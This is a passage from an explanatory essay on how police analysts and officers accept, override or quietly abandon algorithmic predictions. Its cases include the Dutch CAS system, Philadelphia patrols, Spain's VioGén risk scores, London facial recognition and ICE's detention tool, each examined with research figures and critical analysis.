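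A list like this can mislead. When two variables rise and fall together, as house prices and incomes do, the model may attribute their shared effect on the forecast to just one of them. The list also doesn't explain why burglars like the street. But it would have given Fred at least a rough answer to his question about patrols or locks, and Wendy said that even the top three reasons would be something. The national database offered only about a third of the variables that CAS had used in Amsterdam, and in the pilot evaluation Mali and colleagues found that crime history largely determined the forecasts, while the other variables hardly mattered. If the same was true at this station, the usual reason for a red square was earlier crime in or near it.

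How the police organised the work was probably a greater obstacle than the mathematics. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the analysts about twice a year. They saw no harm in this, because they believed that good predictions could and should come from outside ordinary police work. The managers felt no need to understand CAS, and one interrupted an analyst's explanation with "You lost me at http". An analyst who found an error therefore had nobody who would both understand it and act on it, and building a spreadsheet was easier than getting CAS corrected.

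The switch also suited the analysts. They had once waited for managers to give them tasks, but now had, in Wendy's words, "a seat at the table". They had earned that position by giving confident advice, and admitting that they had dropped the official system could have put it at risk. Waardenburg records their growing pride and influence, though she thinks the algorithm's opacity started the change.

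### Who got the credit?

While the analysts were interpreting and trimming the forecasts, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for the largest reduction. In internal messages, its managers gave most of the credit to the learning algorithm.

Waardenburg warns that the fall may have had causes unrelated to the predictions, such as criminals giving up laborious burglaries for cybercrime. The award was for the largest reduction, and among 168 stations some will see a very large fall by chance, especially after an unusually bad year. Burglary was also falling across the country, as the pilot figures show. Even if police work did cause part of the decline, the analysts had by then removed most of the forecasts from the list and added suspects and local details to the rest, so the figure cannot separate the contribution of CAS from that of the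 analysts or the patrols.

The managers still credited the software. One manager, Harry, said that CAS gave direction to police work and kept officers from driving around in circles. Waardenburg and colleagues found that police officers, too, increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were objective as the analysts put more of their own judgement into the advice.

Purely as a human check, the curator stage was much stronger than what came before it. The analysts read reports, talked to officers and refused to pass on forecasts they did not believe, and nothing in the study suggests they were careless. They had also spotted what looks like a real flaw in the predicted times.

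But nobody could check the analysts' choices, because their role in making them was hidden. Managers thought the recommendations came from a statistical model, so they had no reason to ask the analysts how often their recommendations turned out well. The data scientists believed that the analysts were making the forecasts meaningful to the police, so they had no reason to find out why the forecasts were no longer used. Each week, the police could have recorded the two places the analysts chose and the two that CAS ranked highest, then counted the crimes in each. Patrols would have complicated the comparison by deterring some of the crime, but a few months of records would still have been informative. Waardenburg did not measure which list was more accurate, and the managers were unlikely to ask for a comparison because they thought there was only one list.

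She recommends regulation and close monitoring to keep analysts from substituting their own choices for the predictions they are meant to translate. That would be a mistake if the analysts' choices were better than the system's. A more modest remedy would be to require analysts to record each override and the reason for it. Over time, these records would show whether a stricter remedy was necessary.

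It is unclear how many other stations did the same. Waardenburg closely observed only one station, but she also attended regional and national meetings of analysts, where those present agreed near the end of her fieldwork that they needed to replace the predictions. Her account covers analysts and managers. Evidence about officers on the street comes from other work, including an experiment on Dutch officers' trust in AI advice and a comparison of Amsterdam and Berlin.

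### The end of CAS

CAS became simpler in its last years, and by the final version an analyst could have been told in one sentence why a square was red. The system stopped using neighbourhood statistics on matters such as income, age and household composition after 2022, according to the justice minister's answers to parliament (van Weel, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*). According to the Algorithm Register, the final version relied on two indicators, both covering 12 weeks: the number of crimes of the relevant type in or around the square, and the number of known suspects of that type of crime living nearby.

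After a regular evaluation of their algorithms, the police decided to phase CAS out from 1 December 2025. The newspaper NRC reported the decision on 24 February 2026 and wrote in its headline that the police had dropped the algorithm quietly. Two days later, the member of parliament El Abassi (2026) put ten questions to the minister in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de minister*. One was whether it was true that CAS had never had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards, and if so, why the police had used it for so long.

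The minister, David van Weel, replied on 30 March but did not give a plain yes or no. He wrote that the police had introduced CAS because they expected better information about common crimes to help them direct their staff, and that the results of preventive measures are difficult to measure. CAS had helped in several teams, he wrote, but its exact operational value was unclear. About a year and a half earlier, the police had begun testing their algorithms more systematically on legal, technical and ethical grounds. They found that the criteria drawn up for CAS no longer met current standards, and concluded that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than the benefits justified. His wording implies that CAS had criteria of some kind, but not that anyone had shown that CAS met them.

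Van Weel did not list discrimination among his reasons, and said the police had received no signs of actual discrimination. Amnesty International had warned that CAS could reproduce existing prejudices, and the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of such concerns. Van Weel acknowledged that the algorithm's results might have led to closer supervision of certain neighbourhoods. He also told parliament that the crime data came from reports filed by residents and businesses. His account leaves out the count of known suspects, which depends partly on whom the police choose to investigate.

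Some of his other assurances described the design of CAS better than its use. He said that its output concerned areas and never persons. This was true of the map, but the advice managers received at Waardenburg's station sometimes came with a suspect's name and photograph. He also said that officers never acted on the risk indication alone, and that deployment always required current additional information and a human judgement. But the pilot teams had sent extra patrols to the marked places based on little more than a list of old burglaries that appeared to confirm the forecast.

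The positive contribution reported in several teams is hard to assess for a similar reason. The managers at Waardenburg's station would probably have reported one too, even though their analysts had almost stopped using CAS.

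## When do patrol officers set a prediction aside?

Even after an analyst and a manager have approved a forecast, the officer in the car can ignore it. She may do so because she knows the suspected burglar moved away last week, or because she is bored or has ten calls waiting. These refusals look the same in a patrol log, but only the first is a reason to doubt the forecast. The most detailed evidence on why officers object comes from Philadelphia, where researchers rode in the back of patrol cars during the 2015–16 experiment.

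### In the back of the car

The experiment had two three-month phases. The first dealt with property crime between 8 am and 4 pm, the second with violent crime between 6 pm and 2 am. In each phase, the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group patrolled as usual, and the other three got the roll-call briefing on HunchLab's forecasts. Of those three, one got only the briefing, one also had a marked car dedicated to the predicted places, and one had an unmarked car for the same purpose. For every shift, the software highlighted three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district.

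Eight researchers rode in the marked and unmarked cars for just over 100 randomly chosen shifts. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) analysed the 101 sets of field notes, 79 of them from the property-crime phase. The officers knew a researcher was in the car, which may have changed what they said. Their department had also taken part in several earlier experiments, and some of its senior officers were tired of research. The article covers officers' opinions and does not count how often they left their squares.

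Some officers complained about specific predictions. One described a place that the software had stopped marking shortly before a homicide happened there. Two others said that a square had missed a homicide by a block and that the software didn't move it in the following days, though they expected more shootings nearby. Ratcliffe and colleagues agree that retaliatory shootings happen in nearby blocks soon after a first one, so if the officers remembered the squares correctly, they knew something useful that the map did not reflect.

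The same two officers complained that roughly the same square had come up three nights in a row without any violent crime. This objection is much weaker. In the invented city, a red square has a 5% chance of a burglary on a given evening, so it has an 86% chance of staying quiet for three evenings in a row. An average square, with a 0.2% chance of a burglary each evening, has a 99.4% chance. Three quiet evenings are therefore weak evidence of which kind of square it is. An officer would need to see about 47 quiet evenings in a row before that record was ten times as likely for an average square as for a red one.

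Officers rarely see evidence that a forecast was right, either. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers in a marked square came across a crime of the predicted type in progress, so officers could hardly have learned from patrolling the squares whether the forecasts were good.

Other officers thought that prediction was impossible in principle. One pointed out a man petting a watering can and asked how anyone could expect to predict the next burglary. Yet officers who held this view sometimes wanted the software to be more accurate, and they were comfortable with the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. A supervisor invited the researchers to look at those maps to see "where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted the maps because they showed the past and left the interpretation to the police. If so, officers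 objected mainly to the software drawing the conclusion for them, rather than to the data.

Some officers liked the squares. One who had worked in her district for years was surprised at how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Others said they had more time to talk to residents and pick up information about recent crimes.

Officers with time to spare in a quiet square can also burden the people who live there. On one December night, officers moved a woman on for begging outside a shop and recorded her details for a pedestrian-stop form. Later they told about half a dozen children playing in a dark side street that it was past curfew. The observer thought some people could see this as harassment, but also saw a safety reason for it. An analyst may later read a record like the woman's form as local knowledge, as with the street checks in Canada.

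The angriest complaints were mostly about missed radio calls and a shortage of staff and cars, rather than accuracy. Officers in the dedicated cars did not have to answer radio calls from outside their squares, and many hated leaving that work to colleagues. They were allowed to back up other officers who asked for help, but not everyone understood this at first. One pair cursed the project more with each call they thought they had to miss. The department received no extra cars for the experiment, and a supervisor said that promised cars and overtime never arrived. "We hate the prediction project," one officer said, but added that it would not be so bad if they had the staff and cars they needed.

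### "We knew that"

British police have also objected that the software tells them nothing new. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four large UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. Some did frontline work, while others analysed data, wrote policy or helped to develop the tools. The head of a digital policing unit mocked forecasts that shop theft would be concentrated in shopping malls. A detective inspector said that a tool for domestic violence had recommended people she already expected, from their recent history, to be involved.

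Already knowing that a street is risky is a good reason to ignore a forecast only if the police were already patrolling it at the right time. An officer can know about a risky street and still seldom go there. A chief inspector who was helping to develop a prediction app told Sandhu and Fussey that officers like to drive towards city centres on the main, faster roads, and so miss the hotspots on side roads. The Philadelphia officer who discovered new streets in her own district is an example.

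Several of the British officers also worried about bias, and their explanations were much like those of academic critics. One said that forecasts built on stop-and-search records would point to young black men, because the police stop them disproportionately. Another said that when officers go to hotspots, the "hotspots get hotter", since each visit produces more records. Many interviewees wanted officers to keep the final decision as a safeguard.

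This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Officers' own choices produced the skewed stop records, and an officer who ignores the map and patrols from memory may well be relying on the same history. All 40 people in the study were white, so it cannot show whether ethnic minority officers would trust their colleagues' discretion as much. The bias is a reason to change the data, because an officer can do little about it by skipping a square. Purves and colleagues note that the Los Angeles police adopted PredPol partly because it did not use arrest records.

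The most sceptical officers told Sandhu and Fussey that they would switch the software off, or turn it on and rarely follow it. Their managers expected this. The chief inspector imagined a phone app that would send officers to a hotspot and give them a task there, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. To overcome officers' reluctance, he and a software developer proposed a game in which an officer would score one point for arriving and another for completing the task. The force would publish the scores. Some officers had heard about the idea and planned to use the app only for show. The study relies on interviews, so it doesn't show whether officers acted on these intentions.

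### Resistance that leaves no record

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) used fieldwork in the United States to compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places resisted predictive tools through foot-dragging (complying slowly or half-heartedly) and data obfuscation (obscuring the records that the tools or managers rely on). They feared that the tools would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. The police were under more direct pressure to use the software than the court's legal professionals, who could ignore it without consequences.

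Brayne and Christin conclude that prediction moves discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. This can make it hard to find out what officers did. In a 2019 audit, the Los Angeles police commission's inspector general reported that officers had been inconsistent in recording the time they spent in PredPol's boxes. Purves and colleagues point out that the programme had by then been running for almost ten years. The poor records could come from deliberate obfuscation or carelessness. In either case, a department without reliable records cannot tell whether a forecast failed or officers never followed it.

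Officers also resist in similar ways when there is no forecasting algorithm. Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (2025), in *Negotiating digital traces*, studied two Norwegian police districts where human analysts searched police registers and wrote intelligence reports to guide other officers. In one district, the reports helped managers decide where to send patrols. The researchers interviewed 21 officers there and observed patrols for 50 hours. In the other, analysts used the registers to identify young people who might be drifting into crime, so that crime prevention officers could step in early. The researchers interviewed 18 people there and observed for about 17 hours.

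Patrol officers complained that the reports lacked local context, and searched the registers themselves for something more useful. In the youth project, some experienced crime prevention officers felt they no longer had any value now that analysts chose the candidates. A colleague recalled them saying that 15 years in the same area made them better judges than "these cold computers in the analysis office", although people in that office made the selection. The complaint resembles the one in Philadelphia, which suggests that much of the resentment is about losing a decision to someone at a desk, whatever method that person uses.

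The Norwegian officers' resistance also made the reports worse, because analysts could use only what officers had entered in the registers. One analyst told Gundhus and colleagues that a village officer might know a man was harmless, but analysts couldn't take this into account unless someone had written it down. The crime prevention officers who most resented the new system were reluctant to write things down, and kept what they knew in binders or their own folders. A patrol officer estimated that 20% to 30% of officers wrote 90% of the entries. Reports based on such incomplete records will often miss local facts, and each omission gives officers another reason to ignore later reports.

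Crime prevention officers sometimes disagreed openly by sending a list of names back as unsuitable, but an analyst said he did not necessarily find out why. Even if the officers were right about every name, he could not learn from their decision without knowing their reasons.

### Does it help to explain the advice?

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an online experiment with Dutch police officers that tested two ideas about trust in forecasts. One is that officers distrust forecasts because they cannot see the reasons behind them, so an explanation should help. The other is that officers mainly trust advice that agrees with them, so an explanation may make little difference.

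Each officer read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. The offenders were on the run, and the officer had to help seal off the area by choosing one of two locations. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended a location. The researchers varied two things at random:

- **Agreement:** the system recommended either the location that officers would be expected to favour or the other one. In interviews beforehand, officers had said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always flee by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway counted as the expected choice.
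- **Explanation:** the recommendation came either alone or with a short reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

Local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers. Of these, 152 responded and 124 completed at least one scenario, which gave 294 answers. Their average age was about 48. After each scenario, they rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows:

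| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' expected judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching officers' expected judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement raised trust by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each additional point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds that an officer chose the recommended location, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

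Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI advice only when it confirms what they already thought, but their figures support a milder claim. Even unexplained advice that went against officers' expected judgement scored 4.73 for trust, well above the midpoint of 4. The link between trust and behaviour is also weak. If agreement affected behaviour only through trust, its 0.38-point effect on trust would raise the odds of following the advice by about 10%, moving an undecided officer from a 50% chance to about 52%. Agreement may also affect the choice directly, but the published analysis does not report that comparison. The researchers also left out a group of officers who had received no advice, because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. That group would have shown which location officers chose on their own.

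Officers who received matching advice without an explanation also reported more general trust in technology than those who received conflicting advice without one, which complicates the result. The gap in trust was less than 0.6 points, but the main effect was only 0.38. Selten and colleagues do not think the gap made a substantial difference, partly because the advice itself may have changed how officers felt about technology.

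They call the pattern confirmation bias, which is the same idea as selective adherence, but a perfectly rational officer would show it too. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and knows that the system picks the right one of two locations 70% of the time. If the system recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right this time rises to 90%. If it recommends the other road, the chance falls to 37%. The officer should trust the first recommendation far more, even though the system's overall accuracy is the same. An officer would be biased if they discounted the conflicting advice by more than their real knowledge justifies, but the study couldn't measure that because its scenarios had no right answer.

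Explanations might still help when the advice surprises officers, which is when they most need them. Explaining advice that officers disagreed with went along with a rise of 0.25 points. Explaining advice they already agreed with made no difference, which is unsurprising when the explanation is as obvious as robbers using motorways. The difference between these two results was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. Newcomers might also respond differently from the officers in the study, whose average age was 48. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study comparing kinds of explanation, notes that recent recruits have less professional experience to draw on when they judge a forecast.

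Increasing trust is a poor goal in any case. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer say officers should neither stubbornly reject AI recommendations nor complacently accept them. By that standard, an explanation that exposes a bad forecast has worked, even though it lowers trust. The Dutch analysts who noticed that burglaries were concentrated in the morning block were looking for this kind of explanation.

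### Berlin and Amsterdam

Whether an officer who doubts a prediction patrols differently depends on the police force as well as the officer. In 2021, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam and found that similar systems worked as a cage in Berlin and as a colleague in Amsterdam. Selten and colleagues, summarising the study, attribute the difference to existing administrative habits and culture. Dutch police saw the system as a "helping hand" and used it less restrictively, while it was harder for German officers to depart from its recommendations.

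Comparing two cities cannot separate the effect of culture from that of their other differences. But the comparison fits the unease that many PRECOBS operators elsewhere in Germany and in Switzerland felt about rejecting alerts. It also limits how far the Dutch experiment's results apply to other forces. Officers who are used to treating a system as an aid may say more freely that they distrust it, and a German officer with the same doubts might go to the square anyway.

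The analysts at the station Waardenburg studied had plenty of freedom to depart from the system's advice. That freedom is not enough to make the system good to work with, because its advice cannot improve if people drop it without saying so.

### Which refusals to respect

One way to sort officers' reasons for skipping a square is to ask whether they would still skip it if they knew the forecast was accurate. An officer who has just heard about an arrest would no longer skip it, because the arrest is evidence that the forecast is wrong. An officer who is bored or resents taking orders from an app would still want to leave.

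Designers should respect officers' local knowledge and make it easy to pass on. The Philadelphia officers who wanted a say in placing the squares were asking for this, and those who expected a retaliatory shooting a block away were in effect asking for it too. The software could let an officer send the analyst a short note during the shift, and the analyst could move the square the same evening. The note should contain a fact that someone else can check, such as an arrest or a recent shooting. "I know where crime is" should not be enough, because an officer can say it about any street and it leaves room for prejudice.

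An urgent call also justifies leaving the predicted area, even when the forecast is sound. A 5% chance of a burglary is a poor reason to stay when a colleague is in danger. Managers should plan for this by telling officers before the first shift which calls they may answer, and they should not announce a dedicated car unless they can spare one. Otherwise officers will blame the forecast for a shortage of staff, as some did in Philadelphia.

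Officers kept in a few small squares for most of a shift are likely to get bored, though their boredom isn't evidence against the forecast. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that larger areas might reduce the conflict, because more crime would happen in them. But doubling the sides of a square from 500 to 1,000 feet quadruples the area a patrol has to cover. If all four parts had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one burglary would rise to about 19%, but in practice the added parts would usually be less risky than the original. Short visits to small squares may be a better remedy. PredPol's advice to spend only a small part of a shift in its boxes at least avoided this problem.

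Resentment and fear of losing autonomy are harder to deal with, partly because they are sometimes justified. A domestic violence specialist told Sandhu and Fussey that he felt disrespected by the idea that a machine would replace his expertise. The chief inspector in the same study expected that officers would no longer use their own judgement about where and when to patrol. Reassuring the specialist would be dishonest if the force had adopted that plan. Ratcliffe and colleagues recommend involving people from across the department in planning before the technology arrives, which would at least reveal the disagreement.

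The fear of surveillance has to be addressed separately, because a force can't find out whether the forecasts work without knowing where its officers went. If managers use the same location records to discipline officers, the officers have a good reason to make the records less reliable. A force could promise to use the records only to evaluate the software, but officers would have to believe that future chiefs would keep that promise.

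Awarding points for following instructions looks like the worst of the proposed remedies. It would probably get more officers into the squares, and it might help with those who avoid side roads out of habit. But an officer who skips a square because the burglar is in custody would lose a point, as would one who skips it to get a coffee. Officers would learn to collect the points and not report bad forecasts, and the force would lose its best source of information about the software's errors.

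## When do officers simply accept the system's answer?

A patrol officer can reject a location forecast by driving somewhere else. When software scores a person, an officer usually has to record whether they accept the score, and in some systems officers nearly always do. The main example is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. The estimate determines how much protection the police give her. Police made more than 7.1 million of these assessments, covering over 831,500 women, between July 2007 and January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol that now governs the system.

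### How VioGén scores a case

An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children, answering yes, no or "don't know" for each risk indicator. The woman never fills it in herself. Officers are supposed to compare her account with what witnesses, relatives and the man say. They must finish a first assessment before she leaves the station.

According to Eticas Foundation's outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the software gives each answer a fixed weight and adds up the results. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, called this a "simple algorithm" in a statement for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. He wrote that the items that research links most closely to repeat violence get more weight, but he declined to disclose the formula. The software does not learn from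 new cases.

In an invented version of the formula, a threat with a weapon adds 5 points, jealousy adds 2, "don't know" adds none, and medium risk starts at 6. A woman whose partner is jealous and has threatened her with a knife scores 7, which is medium. If she is too frightened to mention the knife and the officer ticks "don't know", she scores 2, which is low. The arithmetic is correct both times, so an officer who looks only at the total cannot notice the error.

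The real system has four risk levels: low, medium, high and extreme. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. Each level brings compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment, which ranges from 72 hours for extreme risk to 60 or 90 days for low risk. AlgorithmWatch reported that officers protected women with the lowest scores by discreetly checking on them from time to time.

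### Keeping the score 95% of the time

The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' police manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as a probabilistic estimate meant to help a professional make a decision. The current protocol also formally leaves the final decision to the officer, who may agree or disagree with the software.

Officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same figure ten years later, in an article that also ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas concludes that, in practice, the software assigns the protection measures.

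The figure probably makes officers look more passive than they are. They answer the questions on the form themselves, so much of their judgement goes into the score before they see it. Under the current rules, they can also redo the form for up to 72 hours, until the case file goes to the judge, and only the last version counts. An officer who thinks a score is too low may ask the woman more questions and change two answers, and the new score then stands without an override.

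The rule against lowering scores has a similar effect, because an officer who thinks a score is too high can only leave it unchanged, which looks like agreement. The protocol also allows overrides only for facts missing from the form, and a thorough form should omit few.

### Women killed after a low score

By August 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, according to government figures in the same article. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings. In 55 of them (56%), the woman's score had been low or "negligible", a level that existed until 2025.

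Whether this means the scores failed depends on what share of all the women assessed were in the lower levels. If 56% were, the score was useless for predicting killings. If 80% were, partners killed women in the upper levels at about three times the rate of women in the lower ones. Eticas found that 45% of cases were at the negligible level alone, so the true share may be closer to 80%. The police also give women in the upper levels more protection, which should prevent some killings and so make the score look less accurate than it is.

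Killings are very rare even among these women, at about 3 for every 10,000 assessed. Even a good score would leave many of the victims in the lower levels because so many women are there. The figures for further abuse are harder to excuse. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 14% of the women rated at low risk reported being harmed again, as did about 8% of those rated at negligible risk, which few people would call negligible.

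Whether officers should have raised the 55 scores depends on what they knew at the time, which these numbers don't show. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which uses VioGén to illustrate how to classify AI risks, attributes the high acceptance rate to automation bias and describes officers as trusting the score despite warning signs. This may be true of some of the 55 cases, but confirming it would require the case files, because an officer who saw no warning signs would also have left the score unchanged.

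The government has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which has been running since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The new protocol, which took effect in mid-2025, abolished the negligible level, partly because some women at that level later suffered attacks, a few of them serious. Cases that would once have been rated negligible now start at low.

The protocol also requires automatic warnings to the courts when a case could turn lethal, when children are at risk, and when the man has a record of violence against other women. The warning about his record should help most when the victim doesn't know about his past. The other two depend on the officer's answers on the form, so if a woman is too frightened to mention a knife, her case might not trigger a warning. The revision raises the minimum level of protection but does little to make officers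 more likely to question a score.

### Judging a face in seconds

Police in London have much less time to check a computer's answer when they use live facial recognition. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares each one with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If two faces are similar enough, the software sends an alert with both pictures. An officer in a control room decides whether the pictures show the same person and, if so, radios a description to colleagues on the street.

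*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers six test deployments observed between June 2018 and February 2019. Officers were able to judge 42 alerts. They rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. The software had correctly identified eight of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14. It was therefore verifiably right in 19% of the alerts, and the officers' check raised the share to 36% of the stops.

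Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which turned out to be wrong. Halfway through the third deployment, an officer rejected an alert for the first time, after noticing that the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. From then on, officers rejected 16 of 35 alerts, or 46%. They seem to have learned from experience to doubt the software, although the places, watchlists and equipment changed too.

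The officers' briefings had not helped. Officers heard that they should never treat an alert as proof of identity, but at one early briefing they also heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

Lack of time was the bigger problem. In Stratford, the officers making stops stood so close to the cameras that a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert. If they had stood further away, control room staff would have had longer to think, but the team would have lost track of more people. When the radio and tablets failed during a deployment in Soho, an officer gave up on relaying the description and ran after the man himself. It was the wrong man, and a later review found important differences between the two pictures.

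Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers sometimes radioed out a description while still discussing the match, and each time the team on the street tried to stop the person. At the last deployment, officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they could not agree.

A second check, by officers on the street, made matters worse. At the last deployment, these officers had phones that showed them alerts at the same moment as the control room. They never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often stopped people whose matches it had rejected or was still discussing. Of the five stops they decided on themselves, two were right and three were wrong. In at least one of the two correct stops, the control room had already rejected the match.

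A second reviewer is a safeguard only if that person can prevent a stop by rejecting the match. Suppose each of two reviewers independently accepts half of all wrong matches. A quarter of the wrong matches lead to a stop if both reviewers must agree, compared with three quarters if either can order one.

### London in 2025 and 2026

The rate of false alerts from live facial recognition fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the South East Londoner, a local news site. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. In the same period, the system produced false alerts about ten people, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police arrested none of the ten and did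 not stop four of them, so officers may well have caught some of the errors.

At a false alert rate of 0.56%, about one alert in 180 is false. An officer who accepts every alert will be right more than 99% of the time and will get little practice at noticing errors. People who are wrongly flagged then depend on how officers behave after the stop. In one earlier case, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. The documents contradicted the match, but the officers gave more weight to the software. Thompson later challenged the force in court.

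An arrest or a correct match can also make an alert look more useful than it was. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that most people the system flagged that year were not wanted for arrest. Fussey and Murray had already seen watchlists lead officers to stop such people. In Romford, the software once correctly recognised a man whose case the courts had already dealt with, which an officer could not have discovered by comparing two photographs.

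London police are starting to move reviewers away from the street. In October 2025 they began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lamp posts instead of vans. Staff watched the pictures remotely, and the cameras ran only while officers were in the area, according to *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, a news item from the IET, an engineers' association. In six months, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

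Facial recognition results vary greatly by place and watchlist. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. If that match was the only alert, officers who accepted every alert would have been wrong.

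### Officers who did disagree

Few agencies keep detailed records of disagreement. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is an exception. In 2012 it introduced a risk tool to help decide which people to detain while their immigration cases were pending. The tool rated each person's risk of absconding and risk to public safety, then recommended detention or release. The Obama administration hoped it would make detention less common. Officers could disagree with the recommendation but had to explain why, and supervisors could override it.

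Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million of these cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers disagreed with the tool mainly when it rated someone as safe:

| Version of the tool | Dissent when security risk was low | Dissent when security risk was high |
|---|---|---|
| In use after the 2012 election | 33% | 18% |
| In use before the 2016 election | 20% | 2% |

Officers rejected a fifth of the tool's low-risk ratings. The bottom right figure alone would suggest that they accepted whatever the tool produced, but it covers the same officers using the same screen. The pattern looks like selective adherence, since officers followed the tool most readily when it supported detention. It could also partly reflect errors in the low ratings, and Koulish and Calvo did not check how the people concerned behaved after release.

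The timing of the dissent is harder to explain by errors in the ratings. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised tougher immigration enforcement. Over the six weeks around that date, officers dissented from 26% of low-risk ratings. On the Tuesday after the endorsement they dissented from 43.5%, and on the Wednesday from 53.1%. A statistical model in the same paper estimates a smaller effect, with the endorsement widening the gap between low-risk and high-risk dissent by about 4.6 percentage points. But the formula was the same throughout, and its ratings are unlikely to have become so much worse in two days.

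Overall dissent still fell sharply between 2012 and 2016, partly because ICE changed the tool to suit its users. In January 2014 it gave criminal records more weight, so that fewer people would receive a low rating. According to a memo, this should reduce how often supervisors needed to override the recommendations. Further changes in 2015 tied the ratings more closely to enforcement priorities, such as how recently someone had entered the country. Koulish and Calvo argue that after these changes, the tool could no longer measure true risk. The greater agreement was no sign that officers or the tool had become more accurate.

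In June 2017, under Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment software. Officers had already begun to dissent more often that February, according to *Disappearance of discretionary detention* (2020). Hausman found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that the software change also affected decisions, with the share of decisions to release falling from around 10% to around 5%. Officers kept following recommendations to detain at almost the same rate, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. An ICE spokesman nonetheless told Vice, in *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, that deportation officers always make the final decision.

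### Why accepting is easier

Lack of time is the most obvious reason to accept a score, and the most direct evidence of its effect comes from London. The evidence on heavy workloads is less clear. Koulish and Calvo expected busy officers to dissent less, because reading a file and writing an explanation take time. But in busier offices, the officers' bias towards detention was smaller under the earlier version of the tool and larger under the later one.

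Many officers also have nothing to compare the score with. A Spanish officer has just typed everything she knows into the form, and the software returns a summary of her answers. She may doubt the result but have no new fact to challenge it with. Staff in the London control room have only two photographs. In either case, more time would not help much without more information from, for example, a call to a neighbour or an up-to-date court record.

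Requiring written reasons makes disagreeing more work, while accepting usually takes a click. In ICE's figures, officers wrote explanations for a third of the low-risk ratings, which suggests that the requirement doesn't deter those who feel strongly. It may deter officers who are only slightly unsure, and their doubts are worth hearing too. An agency could keep the requirement and also ask for a sentence of explanation in a random sample of accepted cases, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

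Fear of blame may be the strongest reason officers accept the system's answer, but it can also push them to reject it, depending on which mistake would be easier to see. The PRECOBS operators in Germany and Switzerland thought it safer to accept an alert, because a burglary after a rejected one would be their mistake. ICE officers faced the opposite pressure when the tool recommended release. If they released someone who then committed a serious crime, the public might hear about it, but few people would hear about someone they detained needlessly.

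Spanish officers seldom raised scores, although by this reasoning they should have done so often, since a killing after a low score is a highly visible error. One possible reason is that raising a score creates work. The higher level brings compulsory measures, and if these exceed what the officer can provide, she has to tell whoever controls the staff and record the problem in the system. Accepting the official score also gives her some protection from blame, because she can say that she followed the procedure. If she raises one woman's score but not another's, she has to defend both decisions. This is a guess about motives, which interviews with Spanish officers could test.

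### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

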